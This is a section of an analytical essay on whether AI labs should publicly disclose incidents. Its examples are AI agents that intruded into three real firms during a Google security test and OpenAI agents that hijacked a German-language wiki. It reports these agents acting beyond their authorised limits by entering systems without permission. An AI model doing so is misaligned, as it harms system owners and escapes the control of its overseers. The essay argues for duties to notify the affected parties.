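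### Whether to tell the public

Google contacted the affected organisations but didn't disclose the incidents publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked about them. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that no harm had occurred and that the episode resembled a bug bounty. Google also said its model had stopped each time it identified the systems as real.

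The bug-bounty comparison is weak because a company that runs a bounty invites people to test particular systems, and these companies had invited nobody. Google's other points are better reasons for making a calm announcement than for making no announcement, because public notice can also help people who weren't affected by the incident.

Anthropic began its review because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Six days later, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular says it notified the relevant laboratories in late July. The dates suggest that Google learned about its own case from these notifications, though Irregular may have found the problem independently. Without OpenAI's disclosure, all these companies might have taken longer to find out.

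However, Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and that the company had chosen not to disclose it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that OpenAI had treated the episode as misalignment, meaning unintended model behaviour, and the Hugging Face attack as a security incident.

The wiki's owner might not see much difference. In their work on reporting forms, Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. Both the wiki case and Google's three intrusions would qualify as incidents under that definition, even if nobody lost any data.

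The Next Web reports OpenAI's claim that neither it nor the AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The publication disputes this, pointing out that OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On 16 September, OpenAI released its own framework for reporting incidents, along with six previously undisclosed examples of misalignment. Anthropic has also promised clear criteria for what it reports about its models' behaviour and when. If each company interprets its own criteria, two companies could still treat the same event differently.

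The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warns that overly broad mandatory reporting could discourage companies from voluntarily sharing early warnings. This is a reasonable objection to requiring companies to report every strange thing a model does in training. A duty to tell a system's owner that an agent has entered it without permission would be much narrower, and it wouldn't depend on the tester's opinion of how much harm the agent had done.

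A short public account could follow, without the victims' names if publishing them would cause further harm. Anthropic published its account of the first three incidents six days after finding them. AISI took seven days, based on the publication date in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.
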